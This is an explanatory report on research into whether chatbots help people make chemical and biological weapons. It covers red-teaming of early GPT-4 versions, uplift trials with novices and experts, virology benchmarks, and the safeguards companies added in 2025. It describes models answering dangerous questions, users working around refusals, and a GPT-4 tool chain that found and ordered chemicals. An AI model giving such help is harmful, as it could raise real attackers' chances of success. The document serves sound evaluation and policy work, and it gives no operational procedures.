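# Generative AI and the barriers to making chemical and biological weapons

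## The 2023 warning in the GPT-4 report and in Japan

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other material in response to a request, usually in ordinary language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, are its best-known form. Each chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Some of that text is scientific, so developers and governments have asked whether chatbots could contribute to weapons proliferation, which is the spread of weapons, or of the means to make them, to people or states that lacked them. The concern covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons or materials, and chemical and biological weapons in particular.

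The concern appears in two documents from 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), released in March with the model, includes a section on weapons with test results. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a national research agency, published *New Trends in Artificial Intelligence Research (2)* (2023) in July. JST did no tests of its own, and its entry on weapons is based largely on OpenAI's, so the two documents amount to one piece of evidence.

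### What making such a weapon takes

Someone who intends to make a chemical or biological weapon needs to know what to make and how, and needs materials, equipment, practical skill and a means of delivery. Many of the materials are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses, and governments restrict some of them through export controls and licences. Some sellers of made-to-order DNA practise synthesis screening, which means checking what customers order and who they are. Practical skill is largely tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down. People learn it by working in a wet lab, a laboratory for handling real biological or chemical materials.

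In early 2023, a chatbot could provide knowledge and advise on some of the planning around materials, but it could not do the lab work or deliver the weapon.

A little arithmetic shows why this matters. For a person who already has the intent, the chance of success is roughly

P = K × M × S × D

where K is the chance of acquiring the knowledge, and M, S and D are the chances of getting past the barriers of materials, skill and delivery, each given success so far. Take some invented values: K = 0.2, M = 0.3, S = 0.05 and D = 0.2. Then P is 0.06%. A chatbot that doubles K doubles P, to 0.12%, which is a large relative change and a small absolute one. If the chatbot could also coach its user through failed experiments and so raise S from 0.05 to 0.25, P would reach 0.6%. Much of the disagreement about chatbots and weapons comes down to whether their help stops at K.

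The usual measure of that help is uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. A correct answer to a dangerous question is not uplift if a search engine would have led to it just as quickly.

The danger also depends on who receives the help. A model might enable unskilled people to do what experts can already do. This requires no new science, only the ability to find existing knowledge, explain it and correct the user's mistakes, and the danger is that more people could succeed. A model might also enable experts, who already have the skill and perhaps the laboratory, to do something new, such as design an agent that nobody has described. The danger then lies in what they could make. Evidence about one kind of help is of little use in judging the other. For example, a trial with novices, meaning participants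 with little or no training in the relevant science, cannot show whether a model would help a professional virologist. A model may also be able to give one kind of help well before the other, which matters for capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a company has said it will add safeguards.

### OpenAI's tests before the release

OpenAI reported its tests in a system card, a developer's published account of a model's tests and safeguards. From August 2022 the company recruited outside experts for red-teaming, which means trying to draw harmful output from a model. It sought people in chemistry, biorisk and nuclear risks, but also in fields far from weapons, such as education and economics. OpenAI acknowledged that its selection favoured people with higher education or industry experience and with ties to English-speaking Western countries. This probably influenced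 which risks they looked for and how they interpreted what they found.

The testers also examined nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons proliferation. They put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. Research took less time with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, and the information was no less accurate. GPT-4 could produce public but hard-to-find information and explain it in terms a non-expert could follow, which OpenAI called a "key risk driver". OpenAI thought individuals and non-state groups without formal scientific training were most likely to benefit.

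Besides looking things up, the model could describe in general terms how past proliferators had proceeded, including some who succeeded, and usefully criticize plans that a tester proposed. It could rework some biochemical compounds already described online, including harmful ones, and identify mutations that alter a microbe's ability to cause disease. But the testers could not get it to engineer new biochemical substances. This is some evidence that the model would not help experts, though it is weaker evidence than a demonstrated ability would be, because the testers may have missed something the model could do.

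GPT-4 also failed often. Many answers were impractical or too vague to use, or contained factual errors that could delay or sabotage a project. Longer answers were more likely to be wrong, and requests for multi-step instructions were more likely to get vague or inaccurate answers. The model also repeated popular misconceptions about radioactivity. Its wrong answers often looked persuasive, and untrained users, whom OpenAI thought the model would help most, are the least able to spot mistakes. These failures helped safety in 2023, but they are the reason for reassurance most vulnerable to progress, because a more accurate model would remove them.

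OpenAI's judgement that GPT-4 was insufficient for proliferation did not depend on these errors, however. The company described information as one "ingredient" among several. Even with a flawless chatbot, a proliferator would still need dual-use items and laboratory equipment, which are often difficult to acquire. Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, found that outside specialists broadly agreed. Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks, a security research organisation, saw no sign that the model supplied the scientific steps that follow once someone has the materials. John Burden, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Cambridge, doubted that research was the biggest obstacle and worried more about the time that GPT-4 could save.

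When connected to tools, a language model begins to affect the barrier of obtaining materials as well as the barrier of knowledge. In a further test, a tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching chemical literature and commercial catalogues, and asked for purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug, a harmless starting point. The system found some. OpenAI warned that someone could repeat the exercise with a dangerous compound. When the tester ordered one of the chemicals, the supplier's address requirement caused some difficulty but did not prevent delivery, and OpenAI could not say why.

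### What the tests left open

The comparison with search engines does not reliably measure uplift because it had no control group, meaning participants who do the same task without the AI model. In a controlled study, researchers would randomly give half of a group of similar people a chatbot and the internet, and the other half the internet alone. Graders would then score the results without knowing which half produced them. OpenAI did not state how many questions its testers asked, how many people took part or how they judged accuracy. The testers chose the questions themselves and may have favoured ones that suited GPT-4. Anyone who researched the same question twice would probably be faster the second time with any tool. The figure of "several hours" applies to some cases, and OpenAI gave no average.

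A second gap is that the people who saved time were experts, who know what to ask and can recognise a good answer. Their time savings could overstate what a novice would gain, or understate it because novices have more to learn. Faster reading also does not establish that anyone would succeed in the laboratory.

One tester's account suggests how informal the work was. Lauren Kahn, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Gaulkin that she spent about 10 hours with the model, mostly with a version that lacked the safety measures. She looked mainly at disinformation, hacking and the corruption of data in military systems, so she hardly examined weapon-making. Other testers had expertise in chemical weapons and in verifying nuclear warheads, but neither they nor OpenAI disclosed exactly what they had tried. Kahn found the detailed, procedural nature of the answers "a little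 bit novel" but did not consider the overall threat very pronounced. Gaulkin also reported that no one had rigorously compared GPT-4's speed with that of other methods. OpenAI's claim about hours saved therefore seems most likely to rest on a loose comparison by a few people.

OpenAI described the red-teaming as useful but not comprehensive, and did not assess how likely anyone was to use the model for proliferation. The tests showed that GPT-4 sped up some research on proliferation for some experts. The size of the uplift remained unknown, and controlled studies examined it only later.

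The findings also describe early versions of the model rather than the one released to the public. OpenAI trained the released GPT-4 to refuse many harmful requests, but said that many risks remained. It published examples of requests that the early version answered and the released version did not, including one about making a dangerous chemical. Ian Stewart of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies was more concerned that other developers might release models without such safeguards. Burden told Gaulkin that if the unprotected version of GPT-4 became public, "all bets are off", because anyone with enough resources could train it further on chemistry.

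### How the warning reached Japan

The Japanese document comes from JST's Center for Research and Development Strategy. It is mainly a research strategy for raising the social value of AI and strengthening Japan's competitiveness. Weapons are a very small part of it, appearing in two tables in the full Japanese text, *人工知能研究の新潮流２* (2023). In the English summary, JST names deepfakes and impersonation as problems but does not mention weapons.

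The first table lists 17 concerns about generative AI, as background to the rules that governments were then beginning to discuss. The fifth is "possibility of use in weapons proliferation" (兵器の拡散に使われる可能性), which JST does not explain. The line can be traced to OpenAI's system card, whose twelve risks match JST's first twelve concerns in the same order. That list had already appeared in Japanese in a note from Osaka University by カテライ, 井出 and 岸本 (2023), *生成AI（Generative AI）の倫理的・法的・社会的課題（ELSI）論点の概観* (Katirai, Ide and Kishimoto; an overview of the ethical, legal and social issues of generative AI). The Osaka note also covers several of JST's other five concerns, such as copyright and the exploitation of workers who clean training data.

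JST's second table sorts the issues by the stage at which they arise. Under misuse, it lists the "proliferation of dangerous goods and weapons" alongside cyberattacks and disinformation. JST explains this entry as the danger of making drugs or weapons easier to manufacture (薬物や兵器の製造を容易にする危険性). Here JST names its sources, which include OpenAI's report, the Osaka note and Stanford University's *AI Index 2023*.

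The claim became slightly stronger as it was repeated. OpenAI had found that its model shortened research but had judged the model insufficient for proliferation on its own. Katirai and colleagues wrote of a concern that GPT-4 would lower the hurdle to information about weapons proliferation, which is close to the original, but their summary of the risk omits the judgement of insufficiency. JST's second table refers to manufacture. In the terms used above, a finding about K had become a statement about the whole product without any new evidence, probably because a table cell has no room for the other ingredients. A reader who saw the warning only in this form would think it a stronger claim than the tests could support.

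JST has since moved risk closer to the centre of its strategy. In the executive summary of *人工知能研究の新潮流 2025*, the successor to the 2023 document, JST wrote that generative AI had greatly increased fears of misuse, and that the case for countermeasures had shifted from ethics and social principles towards dealing with risks and threats. JST also renamed the research strand it had called "Trustworthy AI" in 2023 to "Dealing with AI risks".

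## First tests of what chatbots add, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI's first testers had compared GPT-4 with search engines only loosely. Over the next two years, OpenAI and other researchers tried to measure the difference properly, testing GPT-4 and its contemporaries in 2023 and more capable models in 2025. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the results don't describe current ones, but Anthropic and OpenAI relied on evidence of this kind when they tightened their safeguards in 2025.

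### A classroom exercise at MIT

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described an exercise in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Three groups of three or four people, all without graduate training in science, spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. They could put 25 questions to GPT-4 and also had GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and some open-source models. The chatbots refused only occasionally. They named four viruses that experts regard as potential pandemic threats, explained in outline how laboratories produce such viruses, and pointed to published protocols.

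From this, Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identified such agents. They thought none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause a deliberate pandemic, and they accepted that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a non-expert through the whole process. They saw limited public knowledge of which agents would work as the main obstacle.

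The exercise had no fourth group using only a search engine. Such a group might have found the protocols too, since they were already online. The students could use search engines on their own devices during the hour, so the chatbots' contribution cannot be isolated. Nobody scored the answers against a standard, and the paper relies on what each group reported at the end. The chatbots also left out a serious technical obstacle to producing one of the viruses, which an untrained student would have had no reason to suspect. Soice and colleagues called the work a qualitative classroom exercise. It is good evidence that the chatbots of 2023 would discuss the subject with beginners, but it does not show whether they helped beginners more than the internet alone would have.

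### Two studies with an internet-only group

Two studies published in January 2024 supplied the missing comparison with internet access alone. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) came from RAND, an American research organisation. In it, 12 teams of three researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack. For each of four fictional scenarios, one team had only the internet and two also had one of two chatbots, which RAND did not name and which dated from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a plan. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew language models, so these were not teams of novices.

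Four specialists in biology and four in security scored the plans, discussed their disagreements and scored them again. The scale ran from 1, for an unworkable plan, to 9, for a flawless one. RAND then combined the biological score B and the operational score O into a measure of viability:

V = √(B × O)

This formula penalises lopsided plans. Scores of 3 and 3 give a viability of 3, but scores of 5 and 1 give only about 2.2, even though both pairs have an ordinary average of 3.

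| Resources | Teams | Average viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 | – | – |
| Internet and chatbot A | 4 | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and chatbot B | 4 | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Both chatbot groups together | 8 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The teams with chatbots did slightly worse on average, but the gap was not statistically significant. Its p-value was 0.64, which means that if chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 64% of such studies. Researchers usually require a figure below 5%. No team in any group wrote a plan that the judges considered satisfactory.

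Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the capability of the models of summer 2023. Twelve teams are too few to support so strong a conclusion. RAND itself estimated that the study could detect only differences of about one point or more. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

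Results from three extra teams suggest that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. Two teams with little experience of biology or language models had chatbots but produced the worst and third-worst of all 15 plans. A team highly skilled with language models produced the best plan, but its chat logs showed that it got the biology mainly by reading academic papers carefully. Fewer judges scored that plan, and it did not go through the discussion stage, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Safeguards also affected the main result, because Chatbot A refused many detailed questions and its users went back to searching the web.

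OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a study of 100 people working alone: 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet, while the other half also had GPT-4. To avoid refusals, OpenAI gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students used the standard version.

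Each person did five tasks, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it. Specialists from the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific marked the answers out of 10 without knowing whether GPT-4 had contributed. GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Average completeness scores rose by 0.82 and 0.41, though OpenAI suspected that people with a chatbot simply wrote down more of what they found. People with GPT-4 were no faster. In 2023 OpenAI had reported savings of several hours in some cases, but the tasks in this study took only 20 to 30 minutes each, which left little time to save.

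None of these gains was statistically significant. OpenAI had made many comparisons, some of which would look impressive by chance, so it set a stricter threshold than the usual 5%. The difference in total accuracy would have passed the usual threshold, OpenAI said, if it had been the only one tested. OpenAI also argued that, for a warning system, missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. That is a good reason not to read "not significant" as "no effect", but a gain of 0.88 is still not established. OpenAI's own description fits the result best: at most a mild uplift, and an inconclusive one.

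The experts seemed to gain more than the students, although OpenAI had expected in 2023 that people without scientific training would benefit most. It is also unclear from the study which group gains more, because the students spent time trying to get around refusals that the experts never encountered, and they were more educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25. Walsh (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that both studies were so limited that policymakers should use them to design better research rather than treat their findings as conclusive.

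### From a written plan to a weapon

Both studies graded only written work, a deeper problem that a larger sample would not have fixed. RAND's judges read plans and OpenAI's read answers to set tasks, and no participant had to grow, make or release anything.

A good written plan can overstate the danger because the person who wrote it may be unable to carry it out. OpenAI's completeness score gave credit for tacit knowledge, but only for what a participant could write down. Both studies mainly measured K, the knowledge term in the earlier formula, plus some planning for the other barriers. A written plan can also understate the danger, because a study that ends with the plan doesn't test whether a chatbot can coach its user through failed experiments.

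OpenAI found that detailed methods and troubleshooting tips were already easy to find online. Since bioterrorism is nonetheless rare, it inferred that laboratory access and expertise were more likely to be the bottleneck. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 attacks with biological weapons among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, or about 0.02%. But rarity alone doesn't show which barrier is responsible. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) pointed out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, and that hardly anyone with the necessary skill seems to want to use it this way. If motive is scarce, a chatbot that helps unskilled people matters mainly because a few of them may already have the motive.

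### The Virology Capabilities Test

By 2025 researchers could test chatbots' advice on failed experiments, though only by questioning the models. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Its authors, from SecureBio (a non-profit organisation that works on pandemic prevention), the Center for AI Safety, MIT and the Brazilian university UFABC, wanted questions that nobody could answer with a quick search. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio told TIME that a typical question describes a virus culture, the conditions and what has gone wrong, then asks for the most likely cause. Many questions include images. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on a later model, counts 279 questions in the full test, 172 of which require images, so the version in use may have changed since 2025.

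Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their declared areas of expertise. OpenAI's o3, then newly released, scored 43.8%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. Scores were also rising quickly, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet improving from 26.9% in its June 2024 version to 33.6% in its October version.

These scores weaken one of the reassurances of 2023, that chatbots had textbook knowledge but not practical laboratory knowledge. Some of what virologists learn from experience or from colleagues can evidently be put into words, and the models could supply it. The scores therefore bear on the skill barrier (S) as well as on K.

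But the test measured the models' answers, not uplift, since no novice took part and nobody carried out the advice. Each question also comes from someone who has already grown a virus and noticed the relevant details, which a beginner might not manage. o3 got more than half the answers wrong, and a beginner would have trouble telling which ones. The test also excludes explicitly hazardous material, according to *Beam Model Technical Report*, so it measures skills close to weapons work but not that work itself.

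How far models outscore experts also depends on the questions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) used a different set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio, on which people averaged 40%, almost double the experts' 22.1% on the first set. The models beat the 40% too. The experts' 22.1% therefore reflects how hard the questions were as much as how little virologists know.

Finding out whether beginners can use such advice requires a trial with beginners. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) later found that access to a model substantially raised beginners' scores on computer-based tasks, and other researchers tested beginners in the laboratory.

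### The chemical evidence

All of these studies concern biology. There is much less evidence on chemical weapons from the same years, and most of it comes from demonstrations of what specialists can do with software.

In the best-known demonstration, which predates ChatGPT, Urbina and colleagues showed that a model built to find new medicines could be turned towards toxic molecules (*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, 2022). The model was a specialist design program, not a chatbot, and its results were computer predictions. Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) distinguishes language models, which mainly widen access to existing knowledge, from the design tools that biologists use. If the same distinction holds in chemistry, the 2022 result concerns help for experts, who could judge the proposed molecules and perhaps make them. It is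 a poor guide to what a novice could do with a chatbot.

Early chemistry agents, which are language models connected to software or equipment so that they can carry out a series of steps, are more relevant. *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023) described one that planned and ran chemical experiments. OpenAI's testers had already built a simpler system by connecting GPT-4 to chemical literature and suppliers' catalogues. Neither exercise compared people who had the system with people who did not.

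There seems to be no published chemical counterpart to the RAND and OpenAI studies from this period. One reason is that developers put biology first. OpenAI said in 2025 that it prioritised biological tests because biological threats could be more severe, and that it also used the results as indicators for chemical weapons.

A model's score on virology questions might be a poor guide to how much it would help someone with a chemical weapon, and could overstate or understate that help. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, overcame the barrier of production in chemistry but not in biology. It made enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill 14 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and Transformer attributed the limited death toll to poor dispersal. The cult's attempt with botulinum toxin failed, according to Mouton and colleagues, because its members did not understand the bacterium.

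### The precautionary decisions of 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI had each set a capability threshold for help with making chemical or biological weapons. In 2025, each company decided to add safeguards to its new model although it could not show that the model had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, acted first, releasing Claude Opus 4 in May under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used before. The threshold for these protections is a model that can "significantly assist" people with basic scientific or technical backgrounds in obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explained that the company had judged its previous leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the threshold not to need them, but could no longer rule out the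 need with Opus 4.

Anthropic cited Opus 4's stronger results on virus acquisition tasks, more worrying behaviour in red-teaming by experts, and better use of tools. Some outside testers also reported that Opus 4 behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, improved less, and Anthropic kept it under the older protections. The evidence thus came from comparing models on tasks related to weapons work, and no trial had shown that a novice with Opus 4 could make a weapon. Anthropic said that it might remove or adjust the new protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

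The protections included classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers and block a narrow range of harmful content. Biosecurity specialists had advised Anthropic that most of the risk lay in help with a long project over repeated exchanges, so the company focused on that kind of help rather than on single facts that anyone could look up. Anthropic also tightened security against theft of the model. Although the threshold covers all CBRN weapons, the classifiers at first covered only biological ones.

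OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classed as "High" for biological risk. OpenAI defined that level as meaningful help to a novice in creating severe biological harm, and OpenAI admitted that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could give it. Three of its tests had human scores for comparison:

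| Test | Human score | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | 40% (average) | Above the human average, but no better than earlier models |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols, 108 questions | 42% (median expert), 54% (expert consensus) | Best of the models tested, but below both |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63% (80th percentile of experts with doctorates), 80% (expert consensus) | Above the first, below the second |

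The agent thus did better than most individual experts on one test and worse than the median expert on another. Web access makes such scores harder to interpret, because a model may look up an answer instead of working it out. OpenAI had earlier reported a score of 43% for o3 on the protocol test, just above the median expert, but the score fell below the median after OpenAI did more to exclude answers that the model could look up. That correction makes sense for measuring reasoning, but where the answer came from would not matter to a malicious user.

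Outside testers found the agent most useful for research that required combining many sources. It correctly answered four of ten very difficult biology questions from SecureBio, against an average of 1.5 for the older o3. The sample was tiny, and SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favoured the agent. The agent failed the hard questions that SecureBio took from the Virology Capabilities Test, as o3 had. Specialists from Signature Science tested whether the agent could help design new biological threats and found no significant uplift beyond existing resources.

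OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of its agent that did not refuse requests. They saw the greatest benefit for graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. A beginner would still need practical skill and judgement, and some of the agent's errors could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars. The experts were more concerned about a resourceful, persistent novice.

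OpenAI argued that earlier models had already been close to the threshold for its "High" classification, and that a series of small improvements could carry a model across it without any single test showing when. This is a sensible argument for precaution, since waiting for a clear result could mean acting too late. But it means OpenAI chose "High" because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, not because it had measured what novices achieved. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for acting without definitive evidence. OpenAI then gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same classification, again acknowledging that it lacked definitive evidence.

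## Trials with novices and suspected misuse, from December 2025

When Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their safeguards in 2025, there was little evidence about what a novice could do in a laboratory with a chatbot's help. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Anthropic had run one laboratory study with eight people and found no evidence of uplift. But a group that small could hardly have revealed any. Three studies that appeared between December 2025 and February 2026 looked at beginners more closely, two in the laboratory and one at the computer.

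### Ten beginners at Los Alamos

The first trial came from Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) described a pilot with ten employees who had no wet-lab experience. Each tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein, using materials the laboratory supplied. Participants were randomly split into two groups of five. One group had only the internet, and the other also had ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model. The work took about three days, and anyone who failed could try once more.

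On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, four people with ChatGPT had finished and three without it. A laboratory test then confirmed the protein for three people in the ChatGPT group and two in the other. Because seven finishers can't be split evenly between two groups of five, the ChatGPT group would have led by at least one person half the time even if ChatGPT had made no difference.

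Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, so the results overstate what either group could have done alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues said the results were consistent with uplift but did not claim to have demonstrated it. They learned more from watching people use the AI. An earlier version of ChatGPT, with video and voice, often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this mistake, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

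### Fifty-seven beginners at the computer

The effect was much clearer in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues at the American AI company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices could use only the internet, while others could also consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

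Novices with the models were "4.16× more accurate" (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. The odds of a correct answer roughly quadrupled, from about 0.05 (5 to 95) to about 0.20 (17 to 83). Accuracy itself rose about three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. This is still a large gain, although more than four in five answers remained wrong.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, the 2025 set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, novices averaged 5.1% without the models and 27.7% with them, compared with 22.2% for experts. Novices with the models also beat experts on a test about human pathogens, but not on one about molecular biology. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI.

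The models gave no advantage on a long virology design task, where novices scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the models didn't help because participants had been given the key scientific paper and didn't have to search for it. If so, much of the models' benefit on other tasks may have come from helping novices find the right information. The result is harder to interpret because the task accidentally left out an instruction and the models refused some requests.

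Only ten people, none from a science or engineering background, did the written and multiple-choice tasks, each working sometimes with the models and sometimes without. The other 47 could program and typically did one coding task each. Some participants had tested models before. These limits make the exact size of the effect doubtful, but novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets, and a gain this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance.

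The models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On the molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49.2% and the assisted novices scored 25.3%. The novices were therefore not getting all the help the models could give, and a more skilful user might have got more. Nearly 90% of the novices with models gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards.

### 153 beginners in the laboratory

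*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest trial so far of how much chatbots help with laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit organisation in Massachusetts, ran the trial at a cost of $1.9 million. According to METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation where one of the paper's senior authors worked, a team of four spent more than a year on it.

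The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 76 could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. All participants had four hours of training in using chatbots before they were assigned to groups, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

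Three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) represented the main stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions. However, they had a fully equipped laboratory, did not need to obtain materials, and did the stages as separate tasks. The trial therefore mainly tested knowledge and skill (K and S in the earlier formula) and left out M and D.

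| Measure | AI and internet | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Later estimate for a typical task | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The first row shows the main result, which Hong and colleagues had chosen in advance. The ratio is 5.2% divided by 6.6%, or 0.79, so people with AI did slightly worse. But only nine people finished across both groups. If two more members of the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18, putting that group ahead. The interval is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter and with AI raising it about two and a half times.

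The trial was this imprecise because the tasks were harder than expected. Its designers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Specialists and practised forecasters, surveyed separately, had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, such as a rise in completion from 6.6% to about 12%.

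Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence, in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. On that estimate, a novice with a 20% chance of success without AI would have a 28% chance with it. The interval around the estimate includes 1 (no effect), so the result does not demonstrate uplift. It also includes 1.5 and 2, so a moderate benefit remains possible. The estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%, which is suggestive but well short of the usual standard of proof. An effect larger than about 2.6 times looks unlikely for these participants and AI models.

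Other measures suggest a small benefit from AI. People with AI succeeded at the cell task about six days sooner on average, and a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Among participants who attended regularly, the difference in success at the cell task was statistically significant (79.7% with AI, 62.5% without), though this was one of many comparisons. Getting further through a procedure matters if a persistent person would eventually finish it.

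These results are hard to translate into a risk of attack. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, so they expected the increase in real-world risk to be much smaller than the laboratory effect.

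### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compared the two February studies and suggested that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. One reason is that a computer task is finished once there is an answer, while in the lab a novice has to know what to ask, spot a bad answer and carry out a good one by hand. A mistake at any point can ruin weeks of work.

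Participants' behaviour in the wet-lab trial fits this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because watching someone do a procedure conveys things that text cannot. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, and heavier AI users did no better at the cell task. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less confident that AI was helping, while the other group became more confident that it would have helped them.

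Researchers disagree about how much of the difficulty lies in tacit knowledge. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argued that instructions are easy to find and that the hard part is handling fragile materials, which people learn through mentorship and repeated failure. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, replied that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. The trial gives Jia and colleagues some support, because more than half of the novices with only the internet managed to grow cells, a task thought to depend on tacit knowledge.

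Many people with AI failed earlier, while still deciding what to do. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, reviews the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task, in which participants first had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method. The trial had counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many of them had requested several pieces, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones.

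On the new count, only 29 people in their last attempt used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. This raises the success rate at the practical stage from 21% (12 of 56) to as much as 41% (12 of 29). The models had often given wrong advice on a problem that needed no manual skill.

The higher rate also has a weakness, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledged. The 29 may have been the more careful participants, and the others might have failed in the laboratory even with good advice. Still, the analysis indicates that the chatbots had not supplied all the knowledge the novices needed, so manual skill was not the only thing they lacked. Part of the barrier was in K, and a more accurate model could lower it.

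The trial used models from mid-2025. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. They tested the newer models' advice but not what novices achieve with it. In May, Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported that Active Site planned a follow-up trial for later in 2026.

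### Developers' assessments of newer models

Test scores have continued to rise. By May 2026, the latest models scored 55% to 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test without human help. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many older test questions no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains were mostly on difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks.

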